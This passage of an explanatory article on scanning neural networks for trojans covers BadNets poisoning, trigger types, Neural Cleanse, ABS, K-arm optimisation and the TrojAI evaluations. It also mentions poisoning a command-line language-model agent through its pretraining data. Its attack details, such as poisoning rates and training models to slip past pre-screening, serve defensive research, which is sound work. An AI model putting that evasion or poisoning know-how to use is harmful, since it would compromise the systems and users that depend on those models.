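# Detecting trojans in neural networks with little or no clean data

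## What is a trojan in a neural network, and what data does a scanner need?

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network. The network handles ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives the output the attacker chose. Ordinary testing rarely exposes a trojan because testers do not know the trigger, so their inputs do not contain it. Researchers have therefore built scanners, programs that examine a trained network and estimate whether it has a trojan. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, and much of it deals with the common case where the person scanning the model has no training data and at most a handful of clean (trigger-free) images.

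### How poisoned data plants a trojan

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed-limit sign". It computes the label using layers of artificial neurons. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by stored weights, adds stored numbers called biases, and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A final step turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights and biases over many example images until the outputs mostly match the correct labels.

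An attacker who can tamper with the training examples can shape the network's weights. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed this with a network that sorted US traffic signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They copied stop-sign images from the training set, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, changed the label to "speed limit" and trained the network on the altered copies along with the originals. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs, a figure known as the attack success rate. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained only on the original images, so a customer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the attack. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit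 sign with 95% confidence.

The network kept the same layout and differed only in its weights. The damage also remained after partial retraining. After Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a trojaned network on Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger.

An attacker can plant a trojan by poisoning a small share of the training data. In *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found an average attack success rate of 30% when they poisoned 0.5% of the data, 82% at 1% and 99% at 10%. An attacker with access to the weights can edit them directly, without poisoning any data, even in the memory of a running system. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, cite one such attack that plants a trojan in a 200-class model in 73.3 milliseconds.

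### Victims and triggers

A universal trojan makes the network assign any input that carries the trigger to the attacker's chosen class, called the target label. A label-specific trojan does this only for inputs from chosen victim classes. Some papers call the universal kind "class-agnostic", "global" or "all-to-one", and the label-specific kind "class-specific" or "class-conditional".

To build a label-specific trojan, the attacker relabels only the victim-class images and adds "cover samples", which are images of other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The cover samples teach the network to ignore the trigger on those other classes. *FREEEAGLE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a face-recognition lock, where a universal trojan would let the attacker sell entry to anyone, while a label-specific one would admit only the attacker, even if other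 people discovered the trigger. Label-specific trojans are also harder to find because the scanner has to guess the victim class as well as the target label.

Triggers vary even more. The yellow square is a patch, which replaces a small block of pixels. A blended trigger spreads a faint pattern over the whole picture. Each pixel becomes α × pattern + (1 − α) × original, where α sets how strongly the pattern shows. Both apply one fixed operation to every image. A filter trigger, such as a vintage-photo effect, recolours the picture in a way that depends on its original content.

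Some triggers need no foreign pattern. For a natural-feature trigger, the attacker picks something that already occurs in photographs. In Fu and colleagues' example, a network recognises sheep correctly unless they stand in a green meadow, when it labels them wolves. A composite trigger combines features of ordinary classes. For example, the network might assign the target label to any image containing both a car and a frog. Input-specific triggers come from a generative model that draws a different pattern for each image, so the scanner has no single pattern to look for.

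Clean-label poisoning is a way to hide poisoned data from anyone who inspects the training set. The traffic-sign attack leaves stop signs with the wrong label, which a person looking through the images could spot. In a clean-label attack, every label is right, and the attacker instead alters the pixels slightly so that the image resembles another class inside the network. Wang and colleagues show pictures that look like deer and are labeled "deer", but whose internal representation is close to that of planes. A network trained on them tends to classify planes as deer.

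No scanner covers this whole range equally well, and some are designed for only part of it. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) covers only triggers of limited size and excludes filter and composite triggers.

### Why the data are missing

In the usual threat model, the attacker controls the training data and process. The defender receives the finished model and can read all its weights, but does not know whether it contains a trojan or what the trigger and target label would be.

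The amount of clean data available for scanning depends on who the defender is. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who outsources training but keeps some clean images to check the result, and the customer can use those images for scanning. The operator of a model-sharing site often has no such images. Engineers download trained networks from Hugging Face or GitHub and buy them on AWS Marketplace, but third parties often upload these models without validation images, as Fu and colleagues point out. Substitute data can also be hard to find. For example, a classifier for a rare disease is trained on medical images that few outsiders are allowed to see.

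Trojans are so far better documented in laboratories than in real attacks. In January, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a large US research programme, reported that hidden triggers were not yet turning up in real attacks. Malicious files on model repositories had instead carried ordinary harmful code. The research has since moved closer to deployed systems. For *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train a language model that operates a computer's command line. With the trigger present, the largest version ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time. In November, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray*, on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of model weights could hijack coding agents in the same way.

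### From the training set to the weights alone

A defender who has the training set can search it for poisoned examples. In data-limited detection, the defender has only a few clean images of each class, which a scanner can use to test whether a candidate trigger changes the label of real images. One such method, Shen and colleagues' K-arm optimisation, assumes fewer than 20 clean images per class. It uses them to reconstruct possible triggers, concentrating on the labels that look most suspicious. Wang and colleagues' first detector needs at least one image per class. In their experiments, it used five per class on two datasets and two per class on a third.

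Data-free detection uses no real inputs. Wang and colleagues' second detector can start from random noise, which it alters until neurons respond strongly. Weight analysis doesn't even run the model. Yu and colleagues' DFBScanner computes statistics on the final layer's weights and biases and looks for a class that stands out.

| Real images available | What the scanner examines | Example |
|---|---|---|
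| The training set | The training images themselves | Searches for poisoned examples |
| Fewer than 20 clean images per class | The model's response to those images with candidate triggers added | K-arm optimisation (Shen and colleagues) |
| At least one clean image per class | The model's response to altered copies of those images | Data-limited detector (Wang and colleagues) |
| None | The model's response to altered noise | Data-free detector (Wang and colleagues) |
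| None | The stored weights only | DFBScanner (Yu and colleagues) |

The table leaves out reference models, which the user already knows to be clean or trojaned and which can matter as much as images. Some detectors train on them, and others use them to set the threshold for flagging a model as suspicious. In a paper's title, "data-free" describes the scan and may not cover this preparation. DFBScanner, for example, uses no images when it scans, but Yu and colleagues trained 160 clean and 864 trojaned models to choose its statistics and set its thresholds, which they tuned to each architecture and dataset. To scan an unfamiliar kind of model, a platform would need comparable reference models, and training those normally requires the data it lacks.

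Papers disagree on which methods need images. Wang and colleagues list Artificial Brain Stimulation, a 2019 scanner, as working without validation data, but Fu and colleagues say it measures neuron activity on clean samples.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a scanner estimates the probability that each of six models is trojaned. It gives the three trojaned models 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the three clean ones 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. If the user flags everything above 0.5, the scanner catches two of the three trojaned models, a true positive rate (TPR) of 67%, and wrongly flags one of the three clean models, a false positive rate (FPR) of 33%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would remove the false alarm without losing a detection, while lowering it to 0.3 would catch all three trojaned models but still wrongly flag one clean model. The user cannot know how each threshold will perform without reference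 models to test it on.

The AUC ("area under the curve") does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly picked trojaned model scores higher than a randomly picked clean one. Three trojaned and three clean models make nine such pairs, and the trojaned model scores higher in eight of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

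Cross-entropy loss measures how accurate the scanner's probabilities are. It is the average, over all models, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the scanner gave to the correct label. A trojaned model with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, while one with a score of 0.4 adds 0.92. The average for the six models is 0.41. Lower is better, and a scanner that always answers 0.5 gets 0.69. Halving all six scores leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but it raises the cross-entropy to 0.64, and the scanner no longer detects any trojaned models at a threshold of 0.5.

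Even a low FPR can create a lot of work when trojans are rare. If a site holds 10,000 models and ten of them are trojaned, a scanner with a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 1% will flag nearly all ten, along with about 100 clean models that somebody must investigate.

### The TrojAI programme

Much of the evidence about scanners comes from the TrojAI programme, described in a final report by Reese and colleagues. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in 2019 and started work in 2020. Contracted research teams wrote the detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and partner laboratories built the models and ran the tests in rounds that were meant to get harder.

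The first round used made-up traffic signs on photographs of roads. According to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the dataset's documentation, teams received 1,000 trained classifiers, half of them trojaned, with labels showing which were trojaned and example images from all five classes. The trigger was a single-colour polygon on the sign. NIST kept another 100 models hidden for testing. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software packages, and NIST ran them on the hidden models using machines without internet access. A public leaderboard showed the scores. Outside groups could also enter.

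A team that resubmits often enough can overfit its detector to the hidden test models by trial and error, so NIST kept a third "holdout" set. To pass round one, a detector needed a cross-entropy below 0.3465, half of what it would get by answering 0.5 for every model. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) gives holdout results for the four teams that had passed on the test models. Two passed again, the better one with a cross-entropy of 0.22 and an AUC of 0.97. The other two failed, with cross-entropies of about 0.40 and 0.41 and AUCs just under 0.9.

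TrojAI later made AUC its main measure. Teams had been spending much effort adjusting their probabilities, for instance by capping them to reduce the penalty for a confident mistake, which did not help separate trojaned models from clean ones. The programme also supplied fewer reference models. Some later rounds offered only one clean model and one trojaned model, which is closer to what a real buyer might have. By the end, the testers had produced 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned, for tasks including object detection, malware analysis and language.

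Even though the testers trained the models themselves, it was not always clear which ones were trojaned. In round one, a software bug mislabelled two of the 100 hidden models as trojaned when they contained no trigger. Natural trojans also caused difficulty throughout the programme. These are trigger-like weaknesses that a clean network can learn from ordinary data, and a scanner that finds one may report an attack that never happened. Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a major problem throughout, although the testers trained the models to high accuracy partly so that ordinary classification errors would not be mistaken for trojans.

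## How can a hidden trigger be reconstructed from clean images?

Someone with a suspect model and a few clean images can look for the trigger by picking a label and searching for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to every image carrying the pattern. This method is called trigger inversion. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the version on which many later scanners build. Its scanner repeats the search for every label and flags the model if one label needs a far smaller pattern than the others.

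### Searching for a pattern that changes the label

Neural Cleanse describes a candidate trigger with two grids of numbers. The pattern P holds the trigger's colours. The mask M sets how strongly P replaces the original picture at each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Stamping the trigger on an image x gives a new image x′:

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · P

The dots mean multiplication pixel by pixel. If a pixel has a brightness of 200 and the pattern has 40 at the same spot, a mask value of 1 changes the brightness to 40, a value of 0 leaves it at 200, and a value of 0.25 gives 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 40 = 160. The formula can express a patch, with a mask of 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, or a blended trigger, with the same small mask value everywhere. It cannot express a photo filter exactly, because no single P gives the right colours for every image.

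For each possible target label t, the scanner looks for the M and P that minimise this sum over the clean images:

L(t, f(x′)) + λ‖M‖₁

Here f is the model and L is its cross-entropy loss for label t, which is near 0 when the model assigns the stamped image to t with high confidence. The term ‖M‖₁ is the sum of the mask values and measures the trigger's size, so a solid 4 × 4 pixel patch has size 16. λ sets how much weight the size gets relative to the loss.

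The search starts with random values for M and P. The scanner stamps the candidate trigger on the clean images, runs the model, and calculates how a slight change to each value would affect the sum. It then shifts each value in the direction that lowers the sum, and repeats. Networks are trained the same way, except that here the weights stay fixed and only the trigger changes.

Neural Cleanse adjusts λ during the search so that the trigger changes the label of more than 99% of the images. Evidence of a trojan therefore has to come from the trigger's size rather than its success rate. In *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), for example, Neural Cleanse found triggers with success rates above 99% for both trojaned and clean classes in models adapted from CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text.

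Neural Cleanse can miss most trojans when it has few images. Wang, Yao and colleagues used the whole training set, though they got similar results with test images. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested Neural Cleanse with fewer images in *ABS*, a paper on a rival scanner. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and triggers that covered 6% of the picture. Neural Cleanse detected about 67% of the trojans with all 50,000 training images, but only 20% with one image per class. With only ten images, the search can find a small pattern that makes the network assign all ten to a clean label.

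The random starting point also affects the result. Liu and colleagues planted a yellow rectangle as the trigger for "airplane" in one model. Neural Cleanse had a 60% chance of reconstructing something close to the rectangle and a 40% chance of producing a wing-like shape.

### Why a small trigger suggests a trojan

In a clean model, a pattern that turns every picture into an "airplane" has to outweigh the features of cats, ships and everything else, which usually means changing many pixels. A universal trojan provides a shortcut, because the attacker has trained the model to let the trigger T override those features. T is itself one solution to the search, so the smallest solution cannot be larger than T. Wang, Yao and colleagues expect the sizes to line up like this:

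smallest trigger for the target label ≤ size of T ≪ smallest trigger for any clean label

The left-hand inequality holds for any trigger that works on nearly all images. The right-hand one is an assumption, and it can fail if a clean label has a shortcut of its own or if the attacker chooses a large trigger. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Neural Cleanse produced an antler-like pattern for the clean label "deer". Wang, Yao and colleagues tried white squares of increasing size on 32 × 32-pixel images of traffic signs, and the reconstructed trigger was no longer unusually small when the square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels.

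The reconstructed trigger doesn't always look like the attacker's. On a model that classified handwritten digits, the original trigger was a white square with a size of 16, and the reconstruction had a size of 12 and was in the same corner. But on a face-recognition model, the attackers had designed a trigger with a size of 3,481 to activate particular neurons. The search found a smaller pattern that set off the same trojan, with a size of 311 and in a different part of the picture.

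### Deciding what counts as unusually small

Neural Cleanse compares the labels with one another, so it needs no reference models. Suppose it scans a ten-class model and reconstructs triggers of the following (invented) sizes.

| Label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger size | 88 | 79 | 101 | 74 | 95 | 21 | 86 | 91 | 82 | 98 |
| Distance from the median | 1 | 8 | 14 | 13 | 8 | 66 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
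| Anomaly index | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 5.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The two middle sizes are 86 and 88, so the median is 87. The second row gives each label's distance from 87. The median of those distances (the median absolute deviation, or MAD) is 8. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 11.86, an estimate of the standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. A label's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 11.86. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median, so it flags label 5, whose index is 66 / 11.86 = 5.6.

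Medians suit this job because one extreme value hardly changes them. The standard deviation of these ten sizes is about 22, mostly because of label 5 itself, so label 5 lies only 2.8 standard deviations below the mean. A trojan with a larger trigger can escape detection. If the other nine sizes stayed the same, label 5 would be flagged only if its trigger were smaller than about 63. A trigger of size 70 would give an index of 1.4, and the model would pass as clean.

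Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six trojaned models and their clean counterparts. Every trojaned model had an index above 3, and every clean one had an index below 2. The test was less precise at identifying the label the attacker had chosen. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, it flagged the correct label along with 23 others.

The test also assumes that most labels are clean. When the researchers planted separate trojans for more than eight of the 43 labels in a traffic-sign model, the small triggers widened the spread of trigger sizes so much that none stood out clearly. The searches still worked, and the trojaned labels all had smaller triggers than the clean ones, so a person looking at the reconstructions might have noticed the trojans.

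### The number of searches

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competition, but computationally intensive. For a universal trojan, any of the model's N labels could be the target, so the scanner runs N searches, each using images from all the other classes.

That search can miss a label-specific trojan, because a pattern that changes the label of every class may be as large as it would be in a clean model. The scanner must instead search with images from one victim class at a time. Each of the N target labels has N − 1 possible victim classes, so this takes N(N − 1) searches.

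| Classes | Searches for universal trojans | Searches for label-specific trojans |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 23 | 23 | 506 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 |

Shen and colleagues timed Neural Cleanse on a single graphics processor. It took an average of 624 seconds per model in TrojAI's first round, where the models had five classes. In round two, it could not finish a 23-class model within 15 hours. If the 624 seconds covered five searches, each took about 125 seconds. At that pace, 506 searches, one for each ordered pair of the 23 classes, would take 17.5 hours, which is consistent with the round-two result. The competition allowed about ten minutes per model in round two, or 1.2 seconds per pair.

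ImageNet is a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. Shen and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse needed more than 55 hours to scan an ImageNet model for a universal trojan. It could not finish scanning for label-specific trojans, which they estimated would take two weeks per model.

Other measurements vary with the model and the hardware, but they also show that scanning is slow. Yu and colleagues report more than eight days for a 250-class model. Object detectors take even longer to scan because the scanner also has to consider where in the scene the trigger might be. Reese and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse and ABS took about 50 hours per object detector on average, while the competition allowed ten minutes.

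Wang, Yao and colleagues suggested that a divide-and-conquer search could reduce the extra computation for label-specific scanning from a factor of N to log N. They tried label-pair scanning on a single trojan in a ten-class digit model and left the detailed evaluation to future work.

### Dropping labels early

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested a simpler way to save time, called pre-selection. They noticed that a search finds a rough trigger in its first few steps and spends the rest refining it. So they ran the search briefly for every label, ranked the labels by trigger size and continued only for those with the smallest triggers.

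On the 1,283-label face model, they stopped the brief searches once the list of the 100 smallest triggers had become fairly stable. They then ran full searches for those 100 labels and for another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal spread of trigger sizes. This cut the total time from 5.2 hours to 1.3. The true target label remained among the candidates, with an anomaly index of 3.92, compared with 3.91 in the full scan.

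Pre-selection fails if the target label's trigger shrinks too slowly at first. Shen and colleagues give the example of a 14-class model from TrojAI's second round that contained a universal trojan. To meet the time limit, the scanner kept only the five labels with the smallest triggers after ten steps. At that point the true target label's trigger was still larger than most of the others, so the scanner discarded that label.

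Clean labels can lead early because the search may quickly find a fairly small pattern for them, such as a natural feature, and then stop making progress, while the target label's trigger may keep shrinking for much longer. In another TrojAI model, the target label's trigger stayed larger than those of many clean labels until the fifth round of optimisation, with each round finding a smaller working trigger than the last. Running every label for longer before choosing would help, but would use up the time that pre-selection is meant to save. K-arm optimisation avoids permanently discarding labels by choosing again at every round.

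### Looking for compromised neurons

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), a scanner by Liu and colleagues, looks inside the network for neurons that the attacker's training has tied to the target label, so it doesn't need to run a separate search for every label. It is named after experiments in which researchers apply electric current to a brain and watch the effect.

ABS first runs the model on a clean image and records the output of every neuron. It then varies the output of one neuron, holding the others in the same layer at their recorded values, and measures how the logits change. Suppose a neuron normally has an output of 20, but raising it to 70 makes the logit for "car" jump far above the rest. If the same thing happens with images of cats, ships and planes, ABS flags the neuron as possibly compromised.

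To rank the neurons, ABS measures how far each one can raise each label's logit. For each label, it takes the smallest rise across all the images, because an ordinary neuron may have a strong effect on some images and little on others. It then subtracts the second-largest of these rises from the largest. This lowers the rank of neurons that raise several logits because they represent a feature shared by several classes.

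ABS runs trigger inversion on only the ten highest-ranked neurons. For each one, it searches for a small mask and pattern that strongly activate the neuron while changing the rest of its layer as little as possible. It then stamps the resulting trigger on clean images it did not use in the search. If most of them switch to the same label, ABS treats the model as trojaned.

ABS's running time depends mainly on the number of neurons. On a traffic-sign model with 43 classes and 110 layers, Liu and colleagues measured about 26 minutes for ABS and 14 hours for Neural Cleanse. On a much larger face-recognition model, ABS took about five hours, nearly all of it spent stimulating neurons, while Neural Cleanse had not finished after 96 hours.

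ABS normally uses one clean image per class. Liu and colleagues also tested it without clean images, using the model to generate a substitute for each class. With these substitutes, three of 23 trojaned models scored below 80% on the final stamping test, and the researchers said they were not claiming that ABS generally works without data. This experiment may explain why later papers disagree about whether ABS needs images.

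The method depends on the compromised neuron ranking in the top ten. Shen and colleagues found that in one trojaned model from TrojAI's first round, this neuron ranked 134th. ABS searched ten uncompromised neurons instead and did not recover the trigger. It would have needed at least 134 searches to reach the right one. Across the first four TrojAI rounds, ABS averaged 69% accuracy and pre-selection averaged 58%, on sets where roughly half the models were trojaned.

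ABS also assumes that a single neuron is enough to reveal the trojan. An attacker who knows this can try to spread the behaviour over several neurons. Liu and colleagues built three such attacks and detected them all, but had to examine the top 40 neurons instead of the top 10.

Label-specific trojans pose a different problem, because a trigger is easier to find by accident when it has to work on only one victim class. In a small test with extra images, ABS found nine of ten such trojans, but it also falsely flagged "deer" in clean models, again because of an antler-like pattern.

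### Searching without a mask

Later researchers also improved the individual search. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, traced many of its failures to the product M · P. Where M is close to 0, changing the pattern's colour has almost no effect, so the search gets little information about which colour would work. While the colour is wrong, raising M does little to help. The search can then get stuck on a trigger that alters a large part of the picture very slightly. On a clean CIFAR-10 model, for example, Neural Cleanse changed 725 of 1,024 pixels to turn planes into dogs, and the resulting trigger worked on 66% of test images.

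Tao and colleagues dropped the mask and gave each pixel value two adjustable numbers, b₁ to brighten it and b₂ to darken it:

x′ = x + 255 · ½(tanh b₁ + 1) − 255 · ½(tanh b₂ + 1)

The method then clips results to the valid range of 0 to 255. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, so each ½(tanh b + 1) lies between 0 and 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. When b₁ and b₂ are strongly negative, the pixel barely changes, and small adjustments to them have little effect. A single curve from full darkening to full brightening would be steepest at "no change", so the search could not easily settle there. A penalty on the two curves replaces the penalty on the mask and pushes most pixels towards no change.

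For the same planes and dogs, the new search needed only 39 pixels and worked on 83% of test images. On eight pairs of ImageNet classes, again in a clean model, it changed between 432 and 822 pixels and took under five minutes per pair. Neural Cleanse changed more than 25,000 pixels and took about nine minutes. The benefit for detection was smaller. Adding the new search to K-arm optimisation raised its accuracy on 300 TrojAI models by 2%, from near 90%.

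Other changes let a search cover more kinds of trigger. UNICORN, one of the methods in Reese and colleagues' report, keeps the mask and pattern but also learns a transformation of the image, so it can look for a trigger in the image's frequencies, for example, instead of its pixels.

Tao and colleagues' method still requires clean images. It also doesn't change the number of searches, so exhaustively scanning a 23-class model for label-specific trojans still means trying 506 pairs of classes.

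## How does k-arm optimisation decide which labels to search?

K-arm optimisation searches for triggers the same way as Neural Cleanse, but splits each search into short rounds. After each round, the scanner selects which label, or which pair of victim and target labels, to work on next. Most of the search time goes to labels or pairs whose triggers are already small or are shrinking quickly.

### Slot machines and candidate labels

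The method is named after a standard problem in decision theory, in which a gambler has a limited number of plays on K slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), each with an unknown average payout. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far will not find out whether another would pay more. One simple compromise is the ε-greedy rule. The gambler usually plays the machine with the best record but, with a small probability ε, picks one at random, so a machine that paid badly at first can still be tried again.

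In scanning, each arm is one possible trojan. A model with N classes has N arms for universal trojans and N(N − 1) for label-specific ones, so the total is

K = N + N(N − 1) = N²

This gives 25 arms for five classes, 529 for 23 classes and a million for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Playing an arm means running its trigger search for a short time, and the reward is how much the trigger shrinks.

The comparison is loose, and Shen and colleagues say only that the bandit problem inspired their design. A gambler wants the largest total winnings, while a scanner has to find one particular arm before time runs out. The scanner's task is closer to the problem in Komiyama, Tsuchiya and Honda's *Minimax Optimal Algorithms for Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification*, where the goal is to find the machine with the highest average payout in a fixed number of plays. Slot machines in these problems usually keep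 the same average payout, whereas a trigger has less room to shrink each time the scanner works on it.

### What counts as a round

Each arm uses clean images from its victim class, or from every class except the target if the trojan is universal. In each round, the scanner adjusts the trigger's mask and pattern until at least 99% of the stamped images get the target label and the mask's total is smaller than it was after the arm's last successful round. The scanner then records the new total and ends the round. If it finds no such trigger within 10 epochs (passes through the arm's images), the round fails.

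When an arm has fewer than 100 images, the 99% condition means the trigger must work on every one of them. This is a weak test with very few images. TrojAI's fourth round supplied only two to five images per class, so a label-specific trigger had to work on at most five. In *EX-RAY*, a later paper from the same group, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found that ABS raised more false alarms in this round than in the two before it. They blamed the shortage of images, which makes it easy to find a meaningless pattern that works on all of them by chance.

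### Screening out unlikely labels

The scanner gives every arm two warm-up rounds before searching for selected triggers. That would take 1,058 rounds for a 23-class model and two million for an ImageNet model. Shen and colleagues therefore added a pre-screening step that removes most arms without searching for triggers.

Pre-screening relies on a side effect of poisoning. In the traffic-sign attack, most of each relabelled picture is still an ordinary stop sign, so the network also learns to associate stop-sign features with "speed limit". For a clean stop sign, "stop" still has the highest logit, but "speed limit" may rank above most of the other wrong labels.

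The scanner runs the model on the clean images and ranks the labels by logit for each image. For universal trojans, it keeps a label that ranks in the top 25% on at least 65% of all images. For label-specific trojans, it keeps a pair of victim and target classes if the target label ranks in the top 25% on at least 90% of the victim class's images. For example, in a 20-class model with 20 images per class, the target must be among the top five labels on at least 18 of the victim class's images.

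Ranking logits takes far less computation than optimising triggers. In an ImageNet model, pre-screening could reduce the arms for universal trojans from 1,000 to 20.

Pre-screening can make the scanner miss a trojan, because it never searches an arm that fails the screening. One 19-class model from TrojAI's fourth round had a trojan that made it classify class-14 images with the trigger as class 8. Pre-screening kept 13 of the 342 possible pairs but discarded the trojaned pair, because class 8 ranked in the top quarter on only 60% of the class-14 images. The scanner did not find a small enough trigger for any of the remaining pairs, so it reported the model as clean.

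An attacker who knows about the screening can also train the model to keep the target's logit low on clean images. Shen and colleagues tried this on ten CIFAR-10 models. Without the extra training, pre-screening always kept the right label. It kept the right label 80% of the time with a moderate penalty on the target's logit, and 50% of the time with a penalty ten times stronger. The models' accuracy on clean images also fell, from 80% to 71.4% with the moderate penalty and to 65.5% with the stronger one.

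The explanation for the raised logit assumes that the attacker relabelled pictures from other classes, which does not happen in clean-label poisoning. Even so, pre-screening did not reduce accuracy in a small test on ImageNet models with a clean-label attack called hidden-trigger poisoning.

### Scoring the remaining arms

The first warm-up round gives each remaining arm a starting trigger size, and the second shows how quickly the trigger shrinks. From then on, the scanner works on one arm per round and uses a score to help choose it:

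A = (S₁ − S) / T + β / S

S₁ is the size of the arm's first working trigger, S is its current size, and T is the total time the scanner has spent on the arm. The constant β is 100,000. The first term is the average rate at which the trigger has shrunk, and the second is larger for smaller triggers. Triggers tend to be large at the start, so the first term usually matters more in early rounds and the second in later ones.

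The paper prints the first term with the subtraction reversed, as (S − S₁) / T. This must be a mistake, because S is never larger than S₁, so the printed term would lower the score of the labels whose triggers shrink fastest. In the paper's own explanation, fast shrinking is a sign of a trojan, and Reese and colleagues describe the score the same way. The README for the paper's code, PurduePAML's *K-Arm Backdoor Optimization*, lists β as a setting but does not give the formula.

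Here is an invented example with two arms, using the corrected sign.

| Arm | First size | Current size | Time spent | Rate term | Size term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 1,900 | 20 | 5 | 53 | 58 |
| B | 6,000 | 3,000 | 20 | 150 | 33 | 183 |

Arm B has the higher score, so the scanner would work on it next even though its trigger is larger. Pre-selection, which uses only trigger size, would select arm A. The printed formula would also select A, because it gives A a score of 48 and B a score of −117.

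Suppose B's trigger has shrunk to 400 after 60 units of time. Its average rate has fallen to 5,600 / 60 = 93, but its size term has risen to 250, so its score is 343. Most of that score now comes from the trigger's small size, which keeps the scanner working on B as progress slows.

The balance between the terms depends on β and on the unit of time. With β at 1,000,000, arm A would lead by 531 to 483. In practice, the choice of β seems to matter little. Shen and colleagues tried values from 100 to 1,000,000 on 40 models, and accuracy and running time stayed stable, apart from slightly longer running times at the low end.

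### Leaving some choices to chance

Before each round, the scanner draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is above ε, which is 0.3, the scanner chooses the arm with the highest score. Otherwise, it chooses at random from all the arms, with equal probability.

Suppose a third arm, C, is for a clean label. Its trigger shrank from 900 to 500 in the first 20 units of time, perhaps because the search found a natural feature, and will not shrink any further. C scores 20 + 200 = 220, which is more than B's 183. As the scanner spends more time on C, the rate term falls towards zero but the size term stays at 200, so C's score never drops below B's. A scanner that always chose the arm with the highest score would stay on C until time ran out.

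Shen and colleagues say that the scanner eventually searches the target label when the other searches get stuck. In this example, it can do so only through a random choice. With 25 arms, the scanner picks B at random in 0.3 / 25 = 1.2% of rounds, or about once every 83 rounds. With 529 arms, it would do so about once every 1,763 rounds. Random choices are therefore much more useful when pre-screening has left only a few arms.

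Shen and colleagues also tracked how the target label's trigger ranked by size during real scans of 100 trojaned models from each of the first four TrojAI rounds. After the warm-up, the target label had the smallest trigger in only 60–70% of the models. That share rose to about 90% as the selective rounds went on.

A longer warm-up would be a poor substitute. The four sets of models took different numbers of rounds to reach the 90% level, and 20 warm-up rounds would mean hundreds of epochs for every arm. In the remaining 10% or so of models, the target label's trigger never became the smallest.

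### Stopping and giving a verdict

The scanner stops when it finds a small enough trigger or runs out of time. It reports a trojan if the smallest trigger it found is below a fixed size threshold, which Shen and colleagues set at 300 for TrojAI models and 350 for ImageNet models.

Neural Cleanse's comparison between labels would not work well here, because the scanner leaves most searches unfinished, and their triggers may be large only because the searches stopped early. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but choosing it requires reference models.

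Shen and colleagues chose their settings using small tests on models from TrojAI's second round. They used 20 clean and 20 trojaned models for β, ε and the size threshold. For pre-screening, they used 20 models with universal trojans and 20 with label-specific ones.

| Setting | Value used | Values tried | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 100,000 | 100 to 1,000,000 | Low values take slightly longer |
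| ε | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | High values take longer |
| Size threshold for TrojAI models | 300 | 100 to 500 | Low values miss trojans; accuracy is stable from 300 to 500 |
| Logit rank needed in pre-screening | Top 25% | Top 15%, 25% and 35% | A stricter limit drops some true targets; a looser one takes longer |
| Share of images needed, universal | 65% | 55%, 65% and 75% | Little change |
| Share of images needed, label-specific | 90% | 70%, 80% and 90% | Little change |

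The scanner itself needs no training, but PurduePAML's README warns that other types of models might need different settings.

The polygon triggers in TrojAI's second round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, according to Liu and colleagues' EX-RAY paper, so a threshold of 300 may seem low. A scanner can still detect a large trigger if the search finds a smaller pattern that sets off the same trojan, as happened with Neural Cleanse's face-recognition model. If no such pattern exists, or the search doesn't find it in time, the scanner wrongly labels the model clean.

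### Separating planted triggers from shared features

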